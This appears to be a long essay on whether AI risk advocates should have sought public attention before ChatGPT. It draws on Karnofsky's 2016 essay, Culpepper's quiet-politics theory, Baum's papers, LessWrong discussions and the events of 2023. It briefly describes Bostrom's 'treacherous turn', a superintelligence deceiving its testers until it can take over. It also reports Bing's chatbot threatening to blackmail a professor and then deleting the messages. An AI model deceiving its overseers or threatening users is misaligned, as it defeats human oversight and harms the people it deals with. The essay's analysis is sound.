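# Could AI Risk Work Have Stayed Quiet After ChatGPT?

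## The argument, and what quiet AI risk work was

AI risk advocates are the researchers, funders and organizations that work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence, including the risk that humans lose control of systems more capable than they are. Until late 2022, most of them did quiet work, seeking influence through experts, officials and companies rather than trying to raise public attention (how much people read, search and talk about an issue). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months AI was an everyday subject of news and politics. Many advocates then began to address the public as well. They also met organized opposition from companies, investors, lobby groups and politicians who acted together against AI safety rules or the people promoting them.

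Advocates still disagree about whether the quiet years were a mistake, and in 2023 some of them complained on the forum LessWrong that they were unprepared for the sudden attention. One defence is that ChatGPT and the fast-improving models after it would have made AI a public matter whatever advocates did, so political opposition would have come anyway. The rival view is that deliberate publicity, begun years earlier, would have settled how the public saw the issue before opponents organized. Both views rest on guesses about events that never happened, and each combines claims that need separate evidence.

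### Why advocates avoided publicity

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published on 6 May 2016, Holden Karnofsky announced a large commitment to the subject and warned against publicizing it carelessly. He worried that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk would feed crude or inaccurate press coverage, which he believed had already happened to some degree, and that such coverage would make premature regulation more likely. AI researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks, and Karnofsky wanted those same researchers to lead the work.

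In 2016, Karnofsky thought regulation would probably slow down AI systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He was wary even of paying people to study the misuse of AI, because they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible. Open Philanthropy planned instead to fund technical research and fellowships, and to talk to people in the field. By the time of the essay, it had asked to talk with 35 AI researchers to whom it had no strong ties. It had held 25 of these conversations, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. This work was quiet but not secret, since Karnofsky explained his reasoning on a public website and hoped to support public analysis of whether and when governments should step in.

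The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, had a different main reason. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said it had spent most of its past on outreach to technical audiences and on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Until recently, it had placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement to halt dangerous development, because such an agreement seemed so hard to get. It also expected little from the public, so it was surprised by how well ordinary people and policymakers received arguments about extinction in 2023, including an article in *TIME* that was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. This is one organization's recollection, so it is weak evidence about what the whole field believed in 2016 or 2020.

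These reasons partly conflict. If the public was not going to care, publicity was a waste of time but did no great harm. Karnofsky feared nearly the opposite, that publicity would work and bring on laws too early. His fear assumes that advocates could affect public attention, while the usual defence of their record assumes that they could not, or not enough to matter. Someone can hold both views by saying that advocates had a small effect on the press in 2016 and that ChatGPT had an enormous one later. But then the argument depends on how large each effect was, and "whatever advocates did" is too strong.

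The case for quiet work did not disappear in 2023 either. When MIRI prioritized policy and communications over research, staff member Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the same update. She expected more from technical arguments aimed at government advisers, regulators and lab decision makers than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, has since argued for keeping public attention to the whole issue low.

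### Three claims that people run together

The dispute contains three claims, and a short name for each saves trouble later.

- The attention claim: the rise in public attention to AI was exogenous, meaning that something outside the advocates' control caused it.
- The opposition claim: organized opposition to AI safety rules would have formed whatever advocates did.
- The framing claim: earlier deliberate publicity would have fixed the frames first. A frame is a description of an issue that tells people what kind of problem it is and who is responsible.

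Defenders of the quiet years usually infer the opposition claim from the attention claim, but the inference does not follow. Companies organize against a licensing requirement, a liability rule or a testing mandate for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), rather than against attention itself, and somebody has to write that rule and push for it. Companies may also lobby for preemption, a federal rule that stops US states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject, but this is mostly worth the money when states are passing laws. If ChatGPT had become just as famous and advocates had proposed nothing costly, attention would have risen just as much, but companies would have had less to fight. Legislators, unions or privacy groups may well have made costly proposals of their own, but the fame of ChatGPT does not establish that they would have.

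Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) starts from a premise close to the attention claim but reaches a nearly opposite forecast, that substantial regulation would probably arrive by default. Barnett concluded that advocates should spend their effort on making that regulation thoughtful, and should prefer careful policymaking to broad public advocacy. In the comments, he added that he expected policies to get much stricter as AI became a larger part of life, and a reader replied that this was less obvious without intervention. One person therefore expects rising attention to produce rules while another expects it to produce resistance to rules, and it could produce both, in proportions that depend on who proposes what.

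The opposition claim also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that some companies would eventually have fought some AI rule, which hardly anyone would deny but which does little to support the defence. The defence depends on the strong version, that the opposition would have been about as early, as well funded and as hostile to advocates in particular even if the advocates had behaved differently.

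The attention claim is ambiguous in a similar way. ChatGPT may have been sufficient for mass attention, meaning it would have made AI famous without any advocacy, or it may have been necessary, meaning nothing short of a product people could try for themselves would have done so. The defence of the quiet years needs only sufficiency, but refuting the framing claim requires necessity, because early publicity is hopeless only if nobody would have listened before there was a product. MIRI's own list of what changed in 2023 does not settle the matter. MIRI credits the new models, but it also calls the public statements of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio pivotal, along with a one-sentence warning about extinction signed by the heads of three leading labs.

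The opposition claim and the framing claim can both be true, though people argue as though one must be false. If opposition follows from business interests, a company that stands to lose money from a testing mandate will fight it whether the public thinks of AI as an extinction danger, a threat to jobs or a marvel. At most, early publicity makes that fight harder for the company to win, and only if the public still holds the early frame after opponents have spent heavily on promoting a different one.

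There is some reason to doubt that they would, or that there would have been a single frame. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) interviewed the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee about the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. More than 70% of the people they surveyed said they knew little about cryptocurrency, which made it about as unfamiliar as AI risk was in 2016. Left-leaning outlets blamed the collapse on a failure of regulation, right-leaning outlets blamed one man's moral failure, and their audiences came away with different explanations. That is an early stage of partisan coding, in which a position becomes a mark of belonging to one party. The comparison is imperfect, though, because FTX, unlike AI risk in 2016, had a prominent Democratic donor at its centre.

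Another criticism is about organization more than framing. After a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that such an outcome may have been foreseeable, because a technical community had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn anger into political action. If that is right, sounding the alarm in 2015 without that coalition would have brought the same trouble sooner.

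### Three histories to compare

Judging this requires comparing the actual history with two hypothetical ones. In the actual history, advocates worked mostly in private until late 2022, then mixed expert work with open letters, media appearances and campaigns for legislation. In the first hypothetical, ChatGPT still appears in late 2022, but advocates keep talking only to officials, companies and other experts. In the second, they campaign for public attention before 2022, years before there is a chatbot to point to.

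The comparison with silence is relevant to the opposition claim, because if silence would have brought the same opponents, going public did little harm. The comparison with early publicity is relevant to the framing claim. An advocate could consistently regret both the quiet of 2016 and the publicity of 2023, or defend both. Nobody can observe either alternative, so the evidence has to come from partial substitutes, such as a measure that experts worked out with little publicity or an early campaign that reached the press.

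### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed a theory of when it helps to stay out of the news. The book is a study of the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In all four countries, the managers of large firms got the rules they favoured, often against substantial political opposition. Culpepper (2010) concludes in the book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

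Where voters do not care, legislators and reporters have no reason to master a technical subject, so they defer to the people who know it. Those people also have lobbyists and sit on the committees that draft the rules. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, retells the case of the Peters Committee, which set out in 1997 to write a voluntary code for Dutch companies. A former chief executive chaired it, and the stock exchange and an association of listed companies had seats, but the unions had none. Dutch companies then ignored its forty recommendations. The committee failed by the usual standard but succeeded for the managers, because they kept their defences against takeovers.

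Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, accepted evidence that powerful Danish unions, like companies, gain from deals made outside the public spotlight, and stressed that all such influence depends on politicians deferring to expertise. AI risk advocates before 2022 fit this description, as a small group with rare technical knowledge and access to officials. But AI companies also have expertise and access, and they have far more money. The theory therefore implies that quiet advocates have a good chance of winning measures that companies accept or are divided on, and a poor chance of winning measures that companies jointly resist. Culpepper argued that groups with fewer resources had their chance of winning on issues where they could attract public attention and concern.

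Public attention does not guarantee a win either. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) compares public fights that business lost with ones it won. Swiss voters approved limits on executive pay in 2013 with 67.9% of the vote, despite business opposition. But they rejected a higher inheritance tax by a wide margin after business warned that investment would leave the country. German banks got capital requirements loosened by campaigning in public, arguing that tighter rules would cut credit to small firms.

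Morgan and Ibsen also hold that people make issues salient by setting agendas and mobilizing, though scandals and crises help. *Corporate political strategies for widely salient issues* (Bonardi and Keim, 2005) likewise traces wide salience to activist-driven cascades of information and reputation, and discusses how firms try to prevent them. Culpepper agrees only in part, since voters in most places care about some subjects, such as income tax, without much prompting. This disagreement is the general form of the attention claim about AI. Once an issue is salient, it may be impossible to make it quiet again. In March 2014 only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three election concerns, but after it became the defining issue of British politics, no appeal to technical complexity could return it to the experts. Silence after 2022 might likewise have come too late to keep AI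 a quiet issue.

Culpepper defines salience as an issue's importance to the average voter relative to other issues. An issue can get a lot of public attention and still count for little when voters judge politicians. Millions of people can read about chatbots every week and still vote on rents and prices, so ChatGPT's fame does not show that companies had lost their advantage. High attention with low importance may be the worst position for advocates, because it alerts their opponents without giving politicians a reason to fear voters. Culpepper described something like this to Grossmann. He said that majorities of voters on the left and the right want more AI regulation, but politicians ignore them for fear of falling behind China and hurting an economy that leans on AI investment. He expects that a scandal or a failure will change this, and that companies will then weaken the resulting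 rules, as American banks did in 2018 with part of the law that followed the financial crisis.

The theory also distinguishes public hostility to AI from organized opposition to AI rules, though both are called "backlash." Public hostility, meaning popular dislike of the technology or the companies that make it, can help advocates because it gives politicians a reason to vote for rules. Organized opposition works against those rules. A resident who objects to a data center is not on the same side as an investor who pays for advertisements against a safety bill, and growth in either kind of backlash is not evidence of growth in the other.

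### What would count as evidence

| Claim | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention was exogenous | Attention jumps when companies release products, and stays flat after advocates' campaigns | Attention rises, and stays up, after advocates' letters, books or campaigns |
| Opposition would have formed anyway | Companies fight rules that advocates had little part in, or that experts prepared quietly; opponents object to costs | Opponents organize only after advocates go public, and aim at them by name; similar rules pass calmly where advocates kept a low profile |
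| Earlier publicity would have fixed the frames | An early frame survives a well-funded rival frame and a change of party leaders' positions | The early frame fades, splits by party, or itself provokes the opposition |

The order of events is often a misleading guide to cause. Products, open letters and bills arrived within months of one another in 2023, so a rise that follows a letter may be due entirely to a model released two weeks earlier. Opponents' stated reasons are also poor evidence on their own, because a company that dislikes a rule for its cost may find it more effective to attack the people behind it. Better evidence comes from cases in which the advocates' conduct varied while the business interest stayed roughly the same.

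## Publicity for AI risk before ChatGPT, 2014–2022

Between 2014 and 2017, a philosopher's book, warnings from famous people and an open letter brought the idea that AI might destroy humanity to newspapers around the world. These efforts were not a single campaign, and some advocates were uneasy about the coverage, as Karnofsky's 2016 essay shows. Still, they are the closest thing to a test of the framing claim, because they came at least five years before ChatGPT, when companies had little to fight.

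### The first wave

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch's interview with Bostrom about the book, starts from a working definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain people care about. Bostrom argued that machines able to improve themselves might quickly become superintelligent, that the result would pursue whatever goal its makers had managed to give it, and that humans could easily be an obstacle to that goal. Although the book is long and dense, it became a bestseller.

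One of Bostrom's arguments implied that the danger would be hard to demonstrate. He thought a superintelligence could deceive its testers by behaving well until it was strong enough that it no longer had to, which he called the "treacherous turn." The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought testers would more likely catch an unsafe system while it was still weak. Seth Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) treats this as an open dispute. Campaigners had no frightening demonstration in 2014, and if Bostrom was right, they could not count on getting one in time.

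Celebrities did most of the publicizing. Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October, he told an audience at MIT that building AI was like summoning a demon, and suggested some regulatory oversight. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Bill Gates said a few weeks later that he was concerned too. None of the three was an AI researcher, which made it easy for AI researchers to dismiss their warnings.

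The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to work on large-scale risks from technology, tried to involve AI researchers. It held a private conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and then published an open letter calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. The letter came with a list of research topics and did not call for legislation. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent academics and founders of Google's AI lab DeepMind. Musk gave $10 million for grants, and Open Philanthropy added more. This publicity was careful and led by the field's own experts, but it did little to improve the tone of the coverage. Baum quotes one worried expert who thought people on all sides were annoyed with journalists for illustrating every article with a picture of the Terminator.

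Musk went further in July 2017, at a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island. He called AI a fundamental risk to human civilization and said governments should regulate it before a disaster, starting with an agency to learn what was going on. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, who had cut regulations in office, reasonably asked why anyone would write new ones before knowing what they were dealing with. Musk had no draft rule to offer, and no state responded to his warning with a safety law for advanced AI before ChatGPT.

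### What came back, and what was left by 2022

In January 2016, after an online public vote, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to the "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. Its president singled out Musk and Hawking, and argued that fear of AI would hold back a technology the country needed for productivity and wages. The people it mocked had mainly asked for research funding, so even mild requests could attract ridicule from an industry-friendly group. But a mock prize costs almost nothing and is a much weaker form of opposition than a lobbying campaign.

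The White House took the subject more seriously but reached a similar practical conclusion. In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published a report on preparing for AI. The report discussed superintelligence, which it might not have done without the publicity of the previous two years. The council agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about it should have little effect on current policy. It thought the best way to prepare for these speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that already existed.

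The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in an essay at the end of 2017 that fear of superintelligence was Silicon Valley's fear of its own kind of capitalism. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that the theory came from Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that leading AI scientists brought it to public notice, and that philosophers and scientists endorsed it before the tycoons did. This account is mostly right, but the exchange also shows how little control the theory's originators had over how the public saw it. By then the most famous person repeating the argument was a billionaire, and even a well-read critic could take AI risk for a billionaire's anxiety.

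In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults what effects they expected from machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than people. About 34% expected the results to be bad on balance, including 12% who chose the worst answer, which mentioned possible human extinction, while 26% expected them to be good. So the idea of extinction was familiar, or at least acceptable, to a minority. There is no comparable survey from 2013, so nobody can say how much of this was due to Hawking and Musk and how much to decades of films.

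Policy had moved even less. Baum was encouraged that early AI bills in Congress had sponsors from both parties. For example, the Democrat John Delaney and the Republican Pete Olson sponsored the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017, and the Republican Elise Stefanik and the Democrat James Langevin sponsored a 2018 bill for a national security commission on AI. In August 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution, introduced by the Republican Kevin Kiley, endorsing 23 principles that the Future of Life Institute had published after a second conference. These measures set up bodies or expressed approval, and they cost AI companies nothing. By late 2022 the United States had no binding safety rules for the most capable models. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law sorted uses of AI by risk and had no special rules for general-purpose models.

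The strongest American policy with some bearing on advanced AI was probably the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China. One AI policy worker in Washington later counted them among the direct successes of people there who cared about the long-term risk, because limiting China's supply would let the US regulate more of the world's AI. Those people deserve less credit than this suggests, since officials who had never thought about superintelligence had sufficient military reasons to want the controls. Still, whatever the advocates contributed came through quiet work, and the wave of publicity achieved nothing of similar weight.

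### People who expected a fight

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research organization, published two papers in 2018 on how the debate might go wrong. According to the institute's summary, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, the first was about people deliberately sowing doubt, either to keep the AI industry free of regulation or to protect research funding. The model was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s claimed that the science on cancer was unsettled and that there was therefore no basis for rules.

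Baum found that, as of May 2018, sceptics of AI risk were running no advertising campaigns and mostly did not attack the scholars they disagreed with. One who had quoted a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump had apologized for it. Only two of the 45 artificial general intelligence projects Baum had surveyed were dismissive about the risks. But Baum thought this could change once the technology was profitable and regulation threatened the profits, since companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft could pay for a campaign as large as any by the tobacco or oil industries.

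Such a campaign would also have unusual advantages. The people who know most about AI build it, so reporters looking for an expert would often find someone with a stake in the answer. Many academic sceptics had no industry money, and their honest doubts, which came partly from earlier collapses in AI funding, would persuade people more than a lobbyist could. Nobody could settle the dispute by observation, because the dangerous system did not exist. Some of the companies also ran the platforms where the public would read about the dispute. Baum also raised the possibility that companies would express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation.

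Three years of loud publicity, from 2014 to 2017, produced mockery and a few dismissive paragraphs but very little organized opposition, so publicity alone was not enough to make opponents organize. They may also have needed a costly rule to oppose, large profits to defend, or both. The period had neither, so it can't show which mattered.

The second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, mainly advised acting early. Baum relied on experiments in which people read a story about a fire, learned that it had not involved volatile chemicals, and still cited the chemicals as the cause. Because corrections work poorly in such cases, it is better to prevent false beliefs from forming. The paper therefore recommended educating the prominent people whom journalists quote, building agreement among experts and then publicizing it, and keeping AI away from polarizing ideologies, since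 partisan bills are much harder to pass in the US. It also recommended inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading argument, and about who has an interest in spreading it, before they encounter it.

Some of the advice was more confrontational. Baum wanted the reputations of public intellectuals to suffer when they got the facts wrong, and suggested spreading the message that the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had written that nobody was trying to build general AI, was "unenlightened about AI." He also hoped that employees would organize against AI companies that spread misinformation, as Google's staff had over a military contract. He acknowledged in the paper that such criticism can damage relations with the people building the technology. An organization that followed all of his advice in 2018 might have provoked the conflict it was preparing for. Baum had little direct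 evidence either way. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *October Newsletter*, he wrote that many talented researchers had closely studied the debates over global warming, but hardly anyone had studied those over AI.

A few other people had similar worries. In an online exchange in early 2020, just after Andrew Yang left the Democratic presidential primary, a philosophy student suggested that when one party takes up an issue, the other tends to take the opposite side, so a Yang nomination might have turned Trump and his voters against the idea of AI risk. The other participant thought the more basic cause was that parties are coalitions, so a group that gets help from one party gives its opponents a reason to join the other. They also disagreed about why AI companies had not behaved like oil companies. The student thought the companies had largely accepted the concern. The other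 participant replied that the companies might have co-opted the more optimistic advocates, while the pessimists kept quiet because they knew they would lose an open conflict. The student was troubled to hear that his might be the only post on the subject.

Around 2019, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, discussed the bad relations between their own field and AI ethics, whose researchers study harms such as biased decisions and surveillance. Vocal people on each side were contemptuous of the other, although the two sets of concerns were compatible. One researcher guessed that the quarrel would get much worse once AI worries became mainstream, and proposed paying for people to visit each other's conferences and writing papers that explained each side's concerns in the other's language. When the institute asked who had time to do this, no one did. The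 guess was a good one. In 2023, prominent ethics researchers publicly attacked the letter that called for a pause in AI development.

### Why the field was not ready

The Oxford story comes from a long discussion on LessWrong in the summer of 2023. Someone who had read the site for ten years asked why people who had worried about AI for two decades had no media training, accessible material or political plans ready when the public became interested. The question was sincere, and dozens of people tried to answer. Their answers were written from memory after the event, and some are self-serving, but they differ enough to be informative.

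The most common explanation for the lack of publicity was a shortage of people. The Future of Humanity Institute had dozens of topics that each deserved an organization, and a typical one got about a fifth of a junior employee's time. An early attempt there to test messages about existential risk for clarity and robustness went nowhere because no one had time for it. People who could have done publicity were also often doing other valuable work. Toby Ord, a senior researcher, was writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that people at the United Nations later read, and his colleague thought this was clearly a better use of his time. Another commenter asked what Jason Matheny should have done instead of co-chairing the task force behind a national AI strategy in 2016 and then founding a Washington think tank, or what Kelsey Piper should have done instead of writing about AI for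 *Vox* from 2018. Technical researchers who had no talent for talking to strangers were not obvious candidates for publicity work.

Others said there had been nothing to ask for. They argued that a campaign can only frighten people if nobody knows which policy would help, and that any plan from 2015 would have needed rewriting every couple of years. One researcher, who had joined an industry lab partly to advise the people making decisions, had expected the subject to go mainstream eventually and the quality of the debate to fall when it did. He was surprised only by the speed. If he had foreseen it, he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance, but he had expected demands to grow gradually as more people came round. Admitting this is more damaging than admitting a shortage of staff, since writing a policy proposal takes a few people and some months.

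Expectations about how AI would develop also mattered. In the 2000s, people in these circles usually expected a brilliant programmer or a small team to find the key insight and produce a superintelligence almost overnight. Public opinion would then have no role, because there would be no period in which AI was impressive and widely used but not yet in control. Several people said that before ChatGPT they had not foreseen that general-purpose AI would become a public matter well before the dangerous kind arrived. One commenter said that belief in a sudden takeoff was less common by the late 2010s, and doubted that it had been the central factor. The reader who asked the question also pointed out that people had two or three years' notice from GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language models.

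Community norms also discouraged publicity. People around MIRI and LessWrong had resisted anything that looked like marketing, because they thought a mass movement would fill up with people who could not argue carefully and that writing to persuade corrupts the writer's own thinking. In mid-2022, a contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk caused a dispute on LessWrong over whether it was too political. One of its organizers said that nearly all the entries were poor anyway, and thought the dispute had discouraged advocacy that many on the site later considered necessary. Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI for academia around 2017, recalled telling colleagues for years that Uber drivers and random academics easily understood the basic case, and said the colleagues took this badly. Others answered that people are also easily persuaded that aliens visit Earth, and that someone who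 understands only the simple version may do harm with it. They gave the example of OpenAI, whose founders set out to build AI because they were worried about it.

Elon Musk, the most prominent voice in the first wave of publicity, co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 partly because of the fears he had been publicizing. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven years later. The advocates' early publicity is therefore part of ChatGPT's history, and the product's arrival was less exogenous than the attention claim implies. This does not make the advocates responsible for the public's interest in AI, since other companies would presumably have released a popular chatbot eventually.

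Some participants rejected the question. One argued that communication had gone very well since ChatGPT and that twenty years of groundwork had made this possible. Existential risk was now a semi-respectable concern, newspapers were broadly sympathetic, polls were favourable, and the British government was funding safety research. The AI policy worker in Washington said they knew ten or twenty people there who were motivated by the issue and had met perhaps a hundred. Most had started before 2022, in ordinary jobs at think tanks and in government, and LessWrong users didn't notice them because they rarely posted there. This is a decent defence of quiet work, but a network of officials and analysts is much more useful for getting a technical measure through than for shaping what millions of newcomers will think the issue is about.

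The best evidence that somebody could have prepared comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. He wrote that in 2022, before ChatGPT, he saw a flood of interest coming. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge he had helped create, were approaching a level at which he expected Google to see AI as a threat to its search engine, and well-connected people at a rich person's party were getting nervous. He cut back his technical research and turned to outreach and introductory documents for experts and the public. He also held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4. His center went on to publish the one-sentence extinction warning of May 2023. He was about a year ahead, which was early enough to be useful. But he was betting that an audience was about to arrive, which is quite different from creating one in 2016.

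### Whether a first impression lasts

The framing claim also depends on an early frame lasting, in this case from about 2016 until after ChatGPT. No one has run experiments on this for AI risk over such a period, but political scientists have run relevant ones on other subjects.

In a 2011 article, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied opinions about carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food, two emergent technologies that most people knew little about. They gave participants arguments for and against each technology, some with scientific facts attached, and later tested how they handled new information. Facts shaped initial opinions no more than values and other background characteristics did, and adding a fact to an argument hardly made it more persuasive. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts as supporting it. This supports the framing claim, since it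 suggests that whoever shapes opinion first can influence how people interpret later information, but it also suggests that careful evidence gives little advantage in shaping that first opinion.

In two experiments published in 2010, one of them about the USA PATRIOT Act, Dennis Chong and Druckman added opposing messages and varied their order and spacing. When people received both sides together, the messages cancelled out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought the matter through as they read held stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message.

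The two results are reasonably consistent. A first frame can last if it leads people to form a real opinion, but it mostly fades if it leaves only a passing impression. A newspaper story about Hawking left only a passing impression on nearly everyone who read it. The few who worked through Bostrom's book could form a real opinion, and a number of them changed careers. However, the experiments lasted for weeks and show how quickly the effect of a single exposure fades. Real campaigns repeat their message, so the experiments cannot rule out that six years of repetition would have produced firmer opinions.

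Inoculation looks more promising, but it relies on a scientific consensus, which AI risk lacked. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, Bolsen and Druckman (2015) ran survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, using hydraulic fracturing and, again, carbon nanotubes. They tested whether warning people about politicization, which means exploiting the uncertainty in science to cast doubt on what scientists agree about, could reduce its effect. Advance warnings did weaken the effect, and they made people more responsive to the scientific consensus when they heard about it. On AI risk, as Baum wrote in 2018, experts disagreed about whether superintelligence was possible, when it might come and how dangerous it would be. Because that disagreement was real, telling the public to ignore people who exaggerate it would have been misleading.

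The protection also wears off. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five preregistered experiments, with 11,759 participants, on how long inoculation against misinformation lasts. Text and video versions could still work after a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade faster. Reminders that refreshed people's memory extended the effect. A campaign that began at the start of 2016 would have needed repeated reminders for almost seven years before ChatGPT's release, for a public that had not yet encountered the misinformation.

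### What a campaign before 2022 could have done

If advocates had decided in 2016 to campaign publicly, they would have had perhaps a few dozen people to spare, taken from research and government work that some of them still think was more valuable. Their evidence would have been DeepMind's victory over a champion at the board game Go and, from 2019, some language models that impressed specialists. Otherwise they had the same arguments as Bostrom, and they had no agreed policy. The likely result is a longer version of 2014–2017, with more headlines, more Terminator references and some extra recruits, a few of whom would have founded AI companies. This probably would not have had a lasting effect on how the public saw AI risk, because people would have had years to forget it. Climate change campaigners also started early, with far more people and much firmer science, and the issue still split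 by party.

Editors, governors and the White House all listened to advocates during the first wave of publicity, so it is wrong to say that nobody would have listened before there was a product. But they did not know what to do next, and the advocates could not tell them.

The regret seems justified when it comes to preparation. A commenter in the 2023 discussion thought a large donor should have spent up to $1 million several years earlier on five to ten accessible books about AI and other catastrophic risks, so that reporters and teachers had something to draw on. Someone could also have drafted a testing or licensing rule, estimated its cost and shown it quietly to both parties. Both projects would have been useful even if ChatGPT had come five years later, and neither depended on the public remembering anything. Long-form work also suits people who think a subject through, the only group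 in the experiments whose opinions last. In practice, they are mostly officials, journalists and academics, so a sensible publicity plan for 2018 would have been much like quiet work, but better written.

None of this would have stopped a company from fighting a rule that threatened its profits. But it might have left the advocates with fewer enemies among people who had no profits to protect, most clearly the ethics researchers. That proposal would have cost conference fares and part of one person's salary.

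## ChatGPT and the rise in public attention, 2022–2023

OpenAI put ChatGPT on a free web page on 30 November 2022 and called it a research preview. More than a million people logged in during the first week, and about 100 million were using it two months later. The attention claim is that ChatGPT and the products that followed made AI a public issue without help from AI risk advocates. This is hard to test because the advocates' most famous statements came only four to six months after the release.

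### The first six months

| Date | Event | Who started it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | A company |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft announces a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model | A company |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | A company |
| 21 March | Google opens its chatbot, Bard, to some users | A company |
| 28 March | The Future of Life Institute's open letter, asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, becomes public | Advocates |
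| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton announces that he has left Google and warns about AI | A researcher |
| 16 May | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies to a Senate subcommittee | Congress |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction | Advocates |

Companies started everything on this list before 28 March. Advocates were already in the press by then, but often because a product had prompted reporters to call them. In February, Microsoft's chatbot told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail and ruin him, and then deleted the messages. *TIME* reported the threats and quoted Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company, as saying it was foolish to connect something so clever and so poorly understood to the internet.

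That article appears in *The Overton Window widens*, a list of mainstream coverage that a LessWrong user posted in late March 2023, a few days before the pause letter. (The Overton window is the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme.) The list also includes pieces from *The New York Times*, NBC, CNBC and *Vox*, and some of the articles mention human extinction. One reader's comment on the list supports the attention claim. The reader, an advocate who had co-written another of the *TIME* articles, was delighted by the coverage but pointed out that Hawking, Bostrom and Musk had been talking about the danger for close to a decade without changing what most people thought.

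Some of the material was older than ChatGPT, though. Ezra Klein's column in *The New York Times* on 12 March relied on a 2022 survey of AI experts. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad. In an NBC interview, two critics of the technology industry illustrated the same figure with an airplane that half its engineers thought had a one-in-ten chance of crashing. AI Impacts, a small research group with close ties to the advocates, had run the survey a few months before ChatGPT came out. The survey is a good example of inexpensive preparation that became useful once ChatGPT had drawn public attention.

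The extinction statement contained no specific demands, which made it easy for the heads of AI companies to sign. Other advocates soon used it to support far-reaching demands. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, cited the statement and favourable polls, and proposed that work on frontier models should take place in a secure international facility. Under that proposal, an AI company could hardly survive in its existing form.

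### What officials said had moved them

Officials mostly cited AI products when they explained their interest in AI. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu of California called in *The New York Times* for a dedicated federal agency to regulate AI. In late March, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry and that the country was not ready for what was coming. A reader posted both statements in the comments under *The Overton Window widens* and said he was not really aware of any US policymakers who had discussed existential risk from AI.

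Murphy's remark is also a reason not to take such explanations at face value. Many people told him that ChatGPT had not decided to teach itself anything. His claim closely resembles one in a talk that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the two critics from the NBC interview, were giving to influential audiences that month. If Murphy got it from them, he was reacting partly to what campaigners had told him about ChatGPT, and not only to the product itself.

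At the Senate hearing on 16 May, seven weeks after the pause letter, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing an imitation of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Altman suggested that the government license the most capable models. Blumenthal was sympathetic to regulation, but when he quoted a 2015 sentence in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, he suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs, until another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear.

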